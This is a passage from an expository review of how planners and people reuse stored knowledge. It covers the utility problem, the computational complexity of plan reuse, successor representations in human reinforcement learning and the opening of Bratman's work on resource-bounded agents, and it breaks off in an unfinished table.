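As a planner learns more rules, the search time they save eventually levels off, while the time spent testing whether they apply keeps rising. Suppose each rule takes 1 millisecond to test at every decision. If ten rules save 40 milliseconds of search per decision, the planner saves 30 milliseconds overall. If a hundred rules save 80 milliseconds, each decision takes 20 milliseconds longer than it would with no rules. Learning more rules therefore eventually makes the program slower, sometimes slower than before it learned anything. Researchers call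 this the utility problem.

Chaudhry and Holder show how this depends on the domain. They built three artificial domains, each with 24 rules for proving goals, and counted the matches their program attempted as it learned. In the first domain, each goal had only one suitable rule, so learned advice about which rule to use only added work. In the second, 18 of the 24 rules had no alternatives, and learning never brought the number of matches below its starting level. In the third, only six rules had no alternatives. Learning reduced the number of matches at first, but further training increased it again.

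PRODIGY's utility check was meant to prevent this, but rules affect one another. Zito-Wolf points out that PRODIGY can credit ineffective rules with part of the savings from good ones, so it may rate both wrongly. Composer, a later program built on PRODIGY, measures what a candidate rule would add to the rules already in use, and adopts it only when there is enough statistical evidence that it helps. This takes many more examples, and in the meantime Composer spends time matching the candidate without getting any benefit from it.

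Chaudhry and Holder suggest a much simpler method, which is to keep every rule and stop training early. In the domains they studied, fewer than five training problems were enough to minimize the computation needed for planning. But these domains were small, and anyone building a planner for a larger domain would still need test problems to find out when to stop. Measuring utility has a similar weakness, because a set of rules that suits one mix of problems can slow the planner down on another.

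In 1996, Kim and Rosenbloom distinguished two causes of the utility problem. A planner may have too many rules, or a single rule may take too long to match. The first problem turned out to be easier to manage than the early results suggested. Kim and Rosenbloom cite work in which programs learned more than a million rules and could still use them efficiently.

Their own work was on the second cause, in a problem-solving program called Soar. Soar solves a problem by working through separate parts and then combining the results. An ordinary learned rule flattens this structure into one long list of conditions. If a rule has two independent parts, one with five possible matches and the other with four, checking them separately means considering nine possibilities, but combining them too early means considering 5 × 4 = 20. In a long rule, this multiplication happens many times.

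Kim and Rosenbloom compared flat rules with rules that kept the structure of the original solution. They tested both on finding paths on a grid and on filling a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal must have the same sum. They divided the magic square into nine problems, each placing the next number. The table gives the average processor time for finding one path or placing one number.

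| Task | No learned rules | Flat rules | Structured rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, per path | 0.46 s | 1.42 s | 0.34 s |
| Magic square, per number placed | 4.51 s | Did not finish | 0.50 s |

On the grid, learning tripled the time with flat rules and reduced it by about a quarter with structured ones. In the magic square, the first flat rule produced more than eight million partial matches, and the program ran out of memory. Whether reuse saves time can depend on how a program stores a result.

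### Adapting an old plan

A planner can also spend less time matching rules if it saves whole plans and looks for a suitable one when a new problem arrives, instead of testing rules at every decision. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, credit Hammond with the first program to plan this way, CHEF, which planned Chinese dishes. CHEF found an old plan for a similar problem, adapted it and saved the result. If a plan failed, CHEF identified the cause, repaired the plan and stored the repaired version so that it could anticipate similar failures. People also reuse sequences of actions, and some language-model agents store plans.

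Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, asked whether adapting an old plan is really easier than making a new one. They define a planning problem by four things: a list of conditions that can be true or false, a list of actions, the initial state, and the goal. Each action has preconditions, and if these hold, it changes the state as follows:

new state = (old state + conditions the action makes true) − conditions the action makes false

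For example, stacking block A on block B requires A to be on the table and both blocks to be clear. The action makes "A on B" true and makes "A on the table" and "B is clear" false. A plan solves the problem if carrying out its actions in order leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal.

In plan adaptation, the planner modifies an existing plan to solve a new problem with the same conditions and actions but a different initial state or goal. Suppose the old plan stacks B on C and then A on B. If the new goal also requires D on top of A, the planner can add a step at the end. If the new goal instead requires the tower to stand on D, the planner can add a step at the beginning that puts C on D.

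### Why adaptation has no guaranteed advantage

Planning in this general form is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within that limit, and every known method can take exponential time. Nebel and Koehler prove that adapting an old plan is no easier in the worst case, even if the new goal has just one more condition than the old one.

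They argue that a fast way to adapt a plan whenever the goal gained one condition would also be a fast way to plan from nothing. A planner could start with an empty goal, which an empty plan satisfies, and add the conditions of the real goal one at a time, adapting the plan after each. A goal with ten conditions would take ten fast adaptations. So if planning is hard, adaptation must be hard too.

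Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* proves a similar result for a single change in the initial state. For example, suppose a robot has to rearrange a warehouse, which is a hard planning problem, but it also has a button that puts everything in its place when the power is on. If the power is on, the plan is to press the button. If the power is off and the robot can't turn it on, that plan is useless and the robot faces the original hard problem, even though only one condition has changed. Liberatore shows that this remains true even if pressing the button is the only possible plan when the power is on, so the difficulty doesn't come from having stored the wrong plan.

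Storing more than a plan can help when the new problem is almost the same as the old one. If at most two conditions differ in a problem with 100 conditions, there are only around 10,000 possible new problems. A planner could work out in advance whether each has a solution and store the answers in a table of manageable size, which is memoisation. Liberatore's result does not count the time this preparation takes. But if any number of conditions in the initial state and goal may differ, no store of moderate size can make every new problem easy, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is wrong. This limit applies to whole libraries of plans and to any notes that a planner stores with them.

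### The cost of keeping as much as possible

Adaptation can even be harder than planning from nothing if the planner has to keep as many steps of the old plan as possible, which Nebel and Koehler call conservative modification. The purpose of keeping steps is to leave fewer new ones to find. But they prove that for some problems, making a new plan takes only polynomial time, while finding out how much of the old plan can be kept is NP-complete. This is true even if the initial states are identical and the goals differ in one condition.

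The proof uses an old plan with two steps for each of a set of yes-or-no questions. One step rules out "yes" and the other rules out "no". The new goal is to answer every question and meet a list of requirements, each of which any one of several answers can meet.

A planner that starts from scratch leaves out all these steps. Both answers to every question remain available, so it can easily meet each requirement in turn. A planner that has to keep as much of the old plan as possible may drop only one step from each pair, which fixes an answer to every question. It then has to find a set of answers that meets all the requirements at once, which is the satisfiability problem and is NP-complete. With 20 questions, there are more than a million possible sets of answers.

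Nebel and Koehler conclude that conservative modification makes sense only when there is a reason to keep the old steps other than saving computing time. For example, if a company has already hired a lorry and told its customers when to expect delivery, changing the plan would cause problems, which may justify a longer search for a new plan that stays close to the old one.

### Finding the right old plan

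Before adapting a plan, a planner has to find one that fits. Two problems may have the same structure but involve different objects, so the planner has to work out which old object corresponds to which new one. A good mapping matches as many old goals as possible to new ones, then does the same for the initial states.

Nebel and Koehler prove that finding the best match is NP-hard, because a fast method could also determine whether one network contains a copy of another, which is an NP-complete problem. Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since eight old blocks can be paired with eight new ones in 40,320 ways, and twelve with twelve in about 479 million. The planner may also have to repeat the search for many of the plans in its library.

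Matching is easy if the goal in both problems is a single tower. For example, a tower of five blocks can line up with part of a tower of eight in only four ways. Researchers had mostly used single-tower problems to demonstrate the benefits of plan reuse. If the goal consists of several towers, matching becomes NP-hard again. But planning with several towers is still easy if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest, since a planner can take all the old towers apart and build the new ones from the bottom up. In this domain, looking for the best old plan can therefore take much longer than making a new one.

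### Tests of two plan-reuse programs

Nebel and Koehler also timed two programs, SPA and MRL. SPA starts its search from an old plan and can add or remove steps. MRL tries to prove that the old plan solves the new problem, and uses a failed proof to find what needs changing.

In the SPA tests, the new problem was to build a tower of eight blocks, and the old plans were for towers of different sizes. The blocks started either all separate on the table or with some already stacked. The MRL tests used problems with blocks that started on the table and problems from an email program, with actions such as reading, saving and deleting messages. Each result is the average of 20 runs, all within 10% of that average.

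| Program | Old problem | New problem | Reuse compared with planning afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Blocks start on the table | Blocks start on the table | Never slower |
| SPA | Blocks start on the table | Some blocks start stacked | Less predictable, sometimes slower |
| SPA | Some blocks start stacked | Some blocks start stacked | Slower more often; adaptation alone could take over five times as long |
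| MRL | Blocks start on the table | Blocks start on the table | Always slower |
| MRL | Email tasks | Email tasks | Faster |

The first three rows show how much SPA depended on the old and new problems having a similar structure. In the last two rows, MRL's planning and adaptation times were almost the same for blocks and email, and the difference between the rows came from matching. Blocks are all of one type, so any block might correspond to any other. The email problems had fewer objects, and a message could not correspond to a mailbox, which ruled out many matches immediately.

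Matching already took a large part of SPA's time with only eight blocks. When SPA reused a plan for nine blocks in the second kind of test, matching took longer than adapting the plan. A planner could use a rough match that it finds quickly, but adapting the plan may then take much longer.

These tests are somewhat unfavourable to SPA. Nebel and Koehler deliberately used its general matching method, rather than its fast method for single towers, to see how it would do in an unfamiliar domain. They also left out the special guidance that makes SPA much faster on block problems. They describe their test cases as narrow and the results as a qualitative indication.

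In earlier tests of another program, PRIAR, reuse was faster in every case, partly because PRIAR became much slower at making new plans as the problems grew. Reuse helps less when the planner is already efficient, as Nebel and Koehler found with MRL on the block problems.

### Replaying decisions instead of editing plans

Nebel and Koehler acknowledge that the proofs concern worst cases and that reuse may often save time in practice. They mention factories that plan how to make new products by modifying the plans for similar ones, which works well because similar designs need similar manufacturing steps. For the warehouse robot, by contrast, a small change in the problem completely changes the solution. Bylander's average-case analysis also found that adapting a plan is easier than planning from scratch when the problems are similar, though Nebel and Koehler doubt its assumption that there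 are exponentially many actions.

Working programs also avoid the extra difficulty of conservative modification, which requires keeping as much of the old plan as possible. They keep whatever parts seem useful and search for the rest. Even PRIAR, whose designers described it as making minimal changes, used a fast procedure that could not have guaranteed that the changes were minimal.

Derivational analogy stores the decisions that led to a plan. When a similar problem comes up, the planner goes through these decisions again and follows those that still make sense. Suppose the metal part in the drill press already has a spot to guide the twist drill. A planner that edits old plans starts with all six steps and has to discover that three are unnecessary. If the planner replays its decisions instead, it sees that the spot is already there and skips the steps for making one. It then has to mount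 the part, load the twist drill and drill the hole. Replay needs a record of how the planner reached its decisions, so editing is more suitable when only the finished plan has survived.

Cox and colleagues cite three studies in which derivational analogy solved problems faster than the same planner did without it. These results seemed to contradict the proof that adaptation can be harder than planning. In 2002, Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau showed that derivational analogy is not conservative, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

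The other negative results still apply to derivational analogy. Nebel and Koehler's argument about adding one goal at a time holds for any method of adaptation, and Liberatore's result about stored information covers records of past decisions. The three studies found that derivational analogy can save time on many problems, but these negative results rule out a guarantee that it will save time on all of them.

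### When plan reuse is provably manageable

De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, looked for conditions that would guarantee fast reuse. They point out that the earlier proofs ignore the main assumption behind reusing plans, which is that similar problems have similar solutions. To take it into account, they measure difficulty by the size of the problem, n, and also by a second number, k, which is small when little needs to change. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if a program can solve it in time

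f(k) × n^c

where c is a constant and f can be any computable function, even one that grows extremely fast. If k is small, such a program can still handle large problems. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, for example, a method that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^30.

In the basic version of the problem, the old plan stays whole and the planner can add steps only before and after it, as in the example with block D. De Haan and colleagues considered four things that might be small, separately and in combination:

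| What is small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of added steps | No |
| Number of different actions available for the added steps | Yes |
| Number of variables these actions mention | No |
| Number of values these actions mention | No |
| Variables and values together | Yes |
| Added steps together with variables, or with values | No |

Each "no" relies on standard assumptions of complexity theory. A variable here is a feature of the situation. For example, a block's location is a variable, and its values are the places the block could be.

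Extending an old plan by only a few steps, as in the first row, can be surprisingly difficult because the planner may have a huge number of actions to choose from. With eight blocks, there are 448 ways to move a block from one block to another, from the table to a block, or from a block to the table. There are therefore more than 18 trillion possible sequences of five added steps, compared with 100,000 if only ten actions were available.

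When few actions are available, the number of added steps no longer matters much. An action always sets the same variables to the same values, so the state depends only on which actions have taken effect and the order in which each last did so. Three actions allow at most 16 such orders, including the one where no action has taken effect, so the planner can reach at most 16 states from its starting point, however many steps it takes.

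These guarantees also hold if the planner keeps only one continuous stretch of the old plan. They no longer hold if it can insert steps anywhere and run the old actions from whatever state results, and the problem is then intractable even if all four numbers in the table are small. The analysis also leaves out the computation needed to find a suitable old plan, because it assumes the planner already has one.

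De Haan and colleagues suggest that reuse could work well for repairing a plan that has failed partway through, if limited resources leave only a few possible actions. Most planning problems have many objects, and therefore many actions, so a planner would need to guess which actions are likely to be useful. Control rules like PRODIGY's could help, but the planner would then also have to spend time checking which rules match.

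## What people store when they plan: action sequences, values and predictions

Psychologists infer what people store for planning from people's choices. Apart from memories of single past episodes, there is evidence that people store sequences of actions, estimates of how good each option is, and predictions of where each option leads.

### Shortcuts in a six-state task

Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, asked people to plan journeys around six states. Each journey started in a random state and lasted three to five moves, and every move won or lost points. Three of the moves lost 70 points, the move from state 1 to state 2 won 140, and the others won or lost much less. Participants tried to get the highest total. Nobody told them how, so the researchers could see which shortcuts they found.

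With two moves available in each state, a five-move journey has 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences. Huys and colleagues found three ways that people avoided much of the search through these sequences.

One strategy was pruning, or giving little or no weight to anything that comes after a large loss. If one of the first two options loses 70 points, a person who prunes completely can immediately ignore 16 of the 32 sequences, but may miss a large gain that comes after the loss.

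People also used fragmentation, which means splitting a journey into shorter parts and planning each part separately. Planning three moves and then two means considering 8 + 4 = 12 sequences, instead of 32 for all five moves at once. But the best first part doesn't always lead to the best journey.

Finally, people used memoisation, reusing sequences of moves they had worked out on earlier journeys. In a commentary on the study, *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015) compare this to travelling on the London Underground. Someone who works near Tottenham Court Road already knows how to get there, and may use that route as part of a trip to the cinema. Someone who is more often at Victoria may start from a different remembered route and take another line.

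These shortcuts can lead to the same choice, so Huys and colleagues fitted computational models to people's behaviour. Each model gives a probability for every possible choice, and researchers look for the combination of strategies that best accounts for the actual choices. Over many journeys, each shortcut produces a different pattern. People who use pruning avoid large losses even when accepting them would earn more overall. Those who use fragmentation plan as far as a natural stopping point, which for most participants was the move that won 140. Those who use memoisation keep returning to particular sequences, which differed between participants depending on their early experience with the task.

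*Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, an earlier study of pruning, shows that people don't prune only because they dislike losses. People planning three moves often accepted a large loss that was followed by an even larger gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move journey, people had more to plan and tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain, even though the points at stake in those three moves were the same.

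### Why people chose 60 points over 70

Daniel and colleagues discuss a five-move journey that starts in state 5. The best path wins the 140 points twice:

| Move | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | −70 | −70 |
| 1 to 2 | +140 | 70 |
| 2 to 5 | −70 | 0 |
| 5 to 1 | −70 | −70 |
| 1 to 2 | +140 | 70 |

Participants most often chose another path, worth 60. It takes longer to reach the 140 points and wins them only once.

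Pruning could explain this because the best path starts with a large loss. Suppose a person gives half weight to everything after a large loss, and halves the weight again after each further one. The best path then seems to be worth

−70 + ½(140 − 70) + ¼(−70) + ⅛(140) = −35

Fragmentation could also explain it. A person who plans only as far as the first 140 points sees a total of 70 on the best path and a higher total on the other. They don't see that the last three moves of the best path leave its total at 70, while the remaining moves of the other path bring its total down to 60.

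This mistake seems to have come from deliberate planning. Daniel and colleagues consider whether people were simply drawn to the large reward. That would have sent them along the shortest route to it, which is how the best path begins, but most people took a longer route. The path they chose was the second best, only 10 points worse than the best.

### How well people divided the task

Huys and colleagues conclude that people divided the task in a way that reduced the computation needed to find values by nearly as much as possible. "Near-optimal" fragmentation here refers to where people divided the task, not how well they planned each part. Within a part, people often searched only some of the possibilities and then took whichever step looked best locally. Huys and colleagues call this pruning of possibilities maladaptive because people did it reflexively when they met a large loss.

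Daniel and colleagues ask how people knew where to divide the task. Finding the best division is itself a hard computation, so the same regress arises as when people choose a construal. In this task, the 140 points marked an obvious place to stop, and it is unclear whether people would divide a task nearly as well without such a cue. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people choose subgoals by weighing how good the resulting plans are against the computation needed to find them, averaged over the tasks they expect to face.

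The layout may have helped too. When participants had no useful fragment for their current state, they tended to move one state further around the circle and try to plan from there. Daniel and colleagues worry that this strategy works only in a task with this structure, though they think dividing a problem this way may be useful more generally.

A stored sequence can also go wrong while a person is carrying it out. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* distinguishes action sequences that people run without regard to the states in between from procedures that check each state before choosing the next action. For example, someone might store the short walk from the bed to the bedroom door as a fixed sequence. Following it without looking saves the most thought, but they will walk into a chair that someone has moved into their path. Checking at each step avoids this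 but takes some of the effort that the stored sequence was meant to save.

### Cached values

People can also store a cached value, which is how good an option has been, without storing what to do after choosing it. Suppose state A leads to state B, where there is a reward of 10, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. B is worth 10 and A is worth 9. An agent that has stored the 9 can compare A with other options without thinking about B.

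The agent learns these numbers from experience. One common rule changes the value of a state each time the agent leaves it:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old value)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before.

Suppose the reward at B rises to 20, and α is 0.5. On the first journey after the change, the agent leaves A before it finds the new reward, so the value of A stays at 9. The value of B then rises from 10 to 15. On the second journey, the value of A rises to 11.25 and the value of B to 17.5. After the third, the value of A is still only 13.5, although its true value is 18. The agent computes very little at each step, but a change in a distant reward affects the values of earlier states slowly, and only if the agent keeps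 making the journey.

Researchers call this model-free learning because the agent doesn't need a model of what leads to what. In model-based planning, the agent uses such a model to simulate what will happen. The agent can adjust to a change as soon as it learns of it, but has to repeat the simulation for every decision. Many psychologists have treated these as two systems, one habitual and one goal-directed, that compete to control behaviour.

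### Planning a few steps and then using a stored value

The two methods can also work together on a single decision. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people simulate the first k steps and then use a cached value for everything after that:

value of an action = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × cached value at the last state reached

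The r's are the rewards the person foresees at each step. Keramati and colleagues call this strategy plan-until-habit. The person relies entirely on the cached value when k is zero and plans everything when k is large enough.

In the chain from A to B, planning just one or two steps ahead improves the estimate of A's value. After the first journey with the new reward, the cached value of A is still 9. Looking one step ahead and using the cached value of B gives 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which the cached value of A reaches only after three journeys. Looking two steps ahead, to the reward itself, gives the correct value of 18.

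Keramati and colleagues tested the idea with a three-stage task. People first chose between two images. Each image led to one of two second-stage states with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. People then made a second choice, which led to one of four final states with the same mix of common and rare outcomes. Only one final state contained a reward at any time. The reward stayed there for about five trials on average, then moved to another final state.

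The next first-stage choice after a reward shows how far ahead a person is looking:

| Previous first transition | Previous second transition | Plans both steps (k = 2) | Plans one step (k = 1) | Uses cached values only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Repeats choice | Repeats choice | Repeats choice |
| Common | Rare | Switches | Repeats choice | Repeats choice |
| Rare | Common | Switches | Switches | Repeats choice |
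| Rare | Rare | Repeats choice | Switches | Repeats choice |

In the second row, the first choice led to its usual second-stage state, but the person then reached the rewarded final state by a rare transition. That final state is easier to reach from the other second-stage state, so someone who plans both steps switches their first choice. Someone who plans only one step tries to return to the second-stage state they were in before the reward, so they repeat the first choice, which usually leads there.

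One group of 15 people had two seconds for each response, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. Planning both steps affected choices more in the group with more time. The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group after rewarded trials, but the groups did not differ significantly after unrewarded ones.

Keramati and colleagues also fitted models that could mix all three strategies. In both groups, the best model of the first choice combined two-step planning with one-step planning and left out the strategy that uses only cached values. The one-step strategy had more weight in the hurried group. At the second stage, where only one step remained, people mixed planning with cached values, which had an average weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. People who relied more on cached values at the second stage also tended to plan less deeply at the first.

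Pruning alone cannot explain these choices. The first stage gave no reward, so a person who looked one step ahead and ignored everything beyond would have valued both images at zero. The cached values estimate the reward from the later steps that the person leaves out.

The groups were small, and the hurried group also completed more trials (500, compared with 350 for the other group). The extra practice may have given the hurried group more useful cached values, which could explain some of the difference in results. The study also measures an average mixture of strategies, so it is hard to tell whether a person chooses a new depth for each decision.

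The depth of planning can also vary between options. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model that simulates further where more thought is likely to improve the decision, and uses cached values for the branches it doesn't explore. This seems a better use of limited time than planning equally far ahead for every option, but the agent has to estimate where thinking will help before doing it.

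### Storing where each state leads

A cached value combines two things: where the agent expects to go and how good it is there. If the agent stores these separately, it can change one without having to relearn the other. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores the expected future states in a table M. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition:

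M(s, s′) = expected total of γᵗ over all the times t at which the agent is in s′, having started in s

In other words, the table records how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits counting for less. A second list, R, holds the reward in each state. The value of every state is then

V = MR

This gives the same values as adding up the rewards step by step. If T is the table of probabilities for a single step, *Reward Bases* shows that the sum can be rearranged:

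V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

I is the table that maps every state to itself, so it accounts for the present. The brackets contain all the calculations that follow transitions into the future, and the agent can store the result.

In the chain from A to B, the agent starts in A and reaches B one step later. The row for A therefore contains 1 for A and 0.9 for B. With no reward in A and 10 in B,

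V(A) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Once the agent learns that the reward in B has risen to 20, it changes one number in R and gets V(A) = 0.9 × 20 = 18. Unlike the agent with cached values, it doesn't need to travel from A again.

But if someone reroutes A to a worthless state C, the true value of A becomes 0. The stored row still contains 0.9 for B, so the calculation still gives 18. The agent can correct the row by travelling from A a few times. Until then, it has the right value for B, 20, but still predicts that A leads to B.

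The table's entries also depend on what the agent usually does, so they can become outdated when a change in reward calls for different behaviour. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to a reward of 10, a right turn leads to nothing, and the agent always turns left. The junction's row contains 0.9 for the left-hand state and 0 for the right-hand one. If a reward of 30 appears on the right, the junction's computed value stays at 9, when it should be 27. The agent may therefore not go to the junction even if it knows about the new reward.

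Each kind of store therefore saves a different part of the work:

| What a person stores | What it saves | What is left to do | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of actions | Searching for the steps | Deciding when to use it, and carrying it out | A move that leads somewhere new, or a change in what is worth reaching |
| Cached values | Looking ahead | Comparing the options | A change in later rewards or transitions |
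| A successor table | Simulating future moves | Combining the predictions with the rewards | A change in transitions, or in the agent's own usual choices |

The successor table takes much more memory than cached values. With 1,000 states and four actions in each, an agent needs 4,000 cached values, but a full successor table has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. Storing predictions of visits to only 20 important states shrinks the table to 20,000 entries, but the agent can no longer account for a reward that appears in any other state.

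The stores also differ in how easily a person can notice that they are stale. Someone following a stored action sequence may notice after one move that they are in the wrong place, if they are paying attention, though deciding how often to reconsider a plan is also a problem. A stale cached value or successor table may go unnoticed for longer. If it makes a good option look bad, the person avoids that option and never gets the experience that would correct the mistake.

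### Testing whether people store predictions

If people plan using a successor representation, they should adapt easily when a distant reward changes, but not when the route to it changes. Momennejad and colleagues tested this prediction in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017).

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Call the sequences P–Q–R and X–Y–Z, and suppose that the first ends with 10 points and the second with 1. People then saw only the later parts, starting from Q or Y, with one of two changes:

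- In the reward condition, R now gave 1 point and Z gave 10.
- In the transition condition, Q now led to Z and Y led to R, but R still gave 10 points and Z still gave 1.

Finally, people chose between the two starting pictures, P and X. The right choice had changed from P to X in both conditions, but people had not seen either starting picture since the change.

With a discount of 0.9, an agent's successor table has an entry of 0.81 for getting from P to R and from X to Z. In the reward condition, the agent calculates that P is worth 0.81 and X is worth 8.1, and correctly switches to X. In the transition condition, it has updated the rows for Q and Y but not those for P and X, so it still calculates 8.1 for P and 0.81 for X and makes the wrong choice. An agent that relies only on cached values fails in both conditions, and one that simulates every step with an up-to-date model succeeds in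 both.

Momennejad and colleagues found that, as predicted, people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. But people still adapted somewhat to changed transitions, which a successor table alone would not allow. A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning could explain both results.

Momennejad and colleagues recognised another possible explanation. People might plan every step with a model but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. They would then make the same mistake without storing any long-range predictions. The junction example can be used to distinguish these explanations. If a reward appears on a path that people know about but seldom take, someone planning with a model can use it immediately, while someone relying on an ordinary successor table should ignore it because the table predicts almost no visits to that path.

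### A larger test with an unexpected result

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, included this comparison in an online experiment with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers and half low-risk. Participants looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. The researchers wanted to know whether people with risky drinking habits rely more on stored predictions, especially around alcohol.

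Each environment had ten states and four possible paths. People first spent 24 trials learning which path was best. They then had nine trials that started partway along a path, where they could discover a change. Finally, they chose a path from the beginning five times, without finding out whether they were right. A control condition measured how often people changed their choice when the best path had stayed the same.

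The strategies make different predictions for the three most informative changes:

| Strategy | A familiar reward grows | The transitions change | A reward appears on a neglected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning every step | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Cached values | Doesn't adapt | Doesn't adapt | Doesn't adapt |
| Ordinary successor table | Adapts | Doesn't adapt | Doesn't adapt |
| Planning, but slow to learn transitions | Adapts | Mostly doesn't adapt | Adapts |

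Across all participants, the odds of adapting were about 25 times higher after the familiar reward grew than after the transitions changed. Momennejad and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted so poorly to changed transitions that their adaptation was indistinguishable from the random changes in the control condition.

But people adapted about as well to a reward on a neglected path as to an increase in a familiar reward, which counts against the ordinary successor table. The low-risk drinkers could have stored the neglected path in the table if they had tried it often enough during learning, but Musial and colleagues found that they had rarely taken it.

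The result fits a planner that learns transitions slowly. It also fits a different kind of successor table, which Musial and colleagues favour. This table predicts where the agent would go if it chose at random, instead of where it usually goes. In the junction example, the row would contain 0.45 for each side. When the reward of 30 appears on the right, the junction's value rises from 4.5 to 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 30 = 18. This is below the true value of 27, but enough to show that the junction has become more attractive. People may have built such a table during the first four trials, when the experimenters made them try each path once.

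Musial and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results. A version of the random-choice table that kept only the states around the final rewards fitted people's choices somewhat better than the slow-learning planner. Both models fitted better when the researchers added some influence from cached values.

People also chose faster after the transitions changed than after the rewards changed, by about 50 milliseconds on average. Musial and colleagues argue that a planner would have needed time to simulate the steps, while someone with a successor table would find the choice easy because none of the relevant stored numbers had changed. But a planner who had barely learned the new transitions might also find their old choice easy. A clearer test, which they suggest, would give people more experience with the later part of the new route before they choose from the beginning.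 This should gradually improve the choices of a slow-learning planner, but not those of someone relying on a successor table.

### Other evidence for and against stored predictions

People's response times to sequences also suggest that they learn to predict several steps ahead. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) used response times to track how people's expectations changed as they learned sequences generated from a network. The best model combined a successor representation with a simpler prediction based on what had appeared recently.

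Kahn and colleagues also found that people seem to learn these predictions faster than researchers have often assumed. In the usual model, information passes back one state at a time, as it did for the larger reward in the chain from A to B. A model with eligibility traces, which are temporary records of the states a person has just passed through, fitted the response times better. These traces let a single experience update the predictions for several earlier states at once. They wouldn't prevent the mistake in the picture task, because people who start from Q have not just passed through P. The findings are about learning sequences, so they don't show that people use the same predictions to choose actions.

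Other results suggest that people don't use a successor representation in every task. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* tested two successor-representation models against the behaviour of people learning a maze within arm's reach, either by touch alone or with sight as well. One learned its predictions directly from experience, and the other computed them from a separate model of the transitions. Neither explained people's behaviour as well as models that combined step-by-step planning with cached values. However, a comparison of overall fit may miss a strategy that shows up mainly when something distant changes.

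The setting also seems to affect which kind of stored information people use. In the experiment by Musial and colleagues, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers showed the successor pattern less strongly in the bar than in the apartment. Contrary to what the researchers expected, high-risk drinkers did not show it more strongly than low-risk drinkers. In the apartment, the odds of adapting to a larger familiar reward were about 73 times the odds of adapting to changed transitions, compared with about 9 times in the bar. The best-fitting model gave cached values slightly more weight in the bar (0.37) than in the apartment (0.31). Musial and colleagues speculate that people who have often made decisions while drinking may have learned that their predictions are unreliable in such places, and so rely on cached values, which take less computation.

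## Keeping a plan or reconsidering it: the Tileworld experiments

A stored plan saves thinking only while the agent follows it without reconsidering. If a commuter decides to take the bus but compares it with the tram again at every corner, the decision saves no thinking. But a commuter who never reconsiders will keep waiting for the bus even when the drivers are on strike. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people with limited time and knowledge need plans that they mostly treat as settled. He then worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack to design an artificial agent that plans this way.

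### Why a limited agent should treat a plan as settled

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that a real agent needs time to compare its options, so it cannot work out the best one afresh at every moment as an ideal agent could. The longer the comparison takes, the more likely the world is to change and make it out of date. Designers of most planning programs at the time avoided this problem by assuming that nothing would change during planning.

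Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon can focus on how to get there in time. They can ignore options that would make them miss it, and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that they will attend. They lose these benefits if they keep reconsidering whether to go. Keeping the plan saves them from repeating that deliberation. This differs from adapting an old plan to a new problem, because they are continuing with a plan made for the present one.

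Nobody can foresee much of the future, so Bratman and colleagues expect plans to be partial as well as stable. A person may decide to buy a book and work out later how to get to the shop and how to pay. A partial plan also conflicts with fewer other plans. Someone who has planned only to buy the book can still spend all their cash at lunch, which a plan to pay in cash would rule out.

### The filter and the override

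In their design, which researchers later named IRMA, one part of the program proposes options for filling gaps in existing plans, and another proposes options when the surroundings change. A filter then blocks every option that is incompatible with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It could check only whether a new option overlaps in time or place with something the agent already intends to do. Such a simple test will sometimes let an incompatible option through or block a compatible one.

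An override works alongside the filter and lists conditions under which a blocked option is important enough to make the agent reconsider its plan. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against its intended action and may still keep the plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider, and bold when it continues without reconsidering.

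They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie expects to fix a terminal's faulty display by replacing the picture tube, so it brings a new one along.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result of deliberating, actual or hypothetical | Was this the better course? |
|---|---|---|---|
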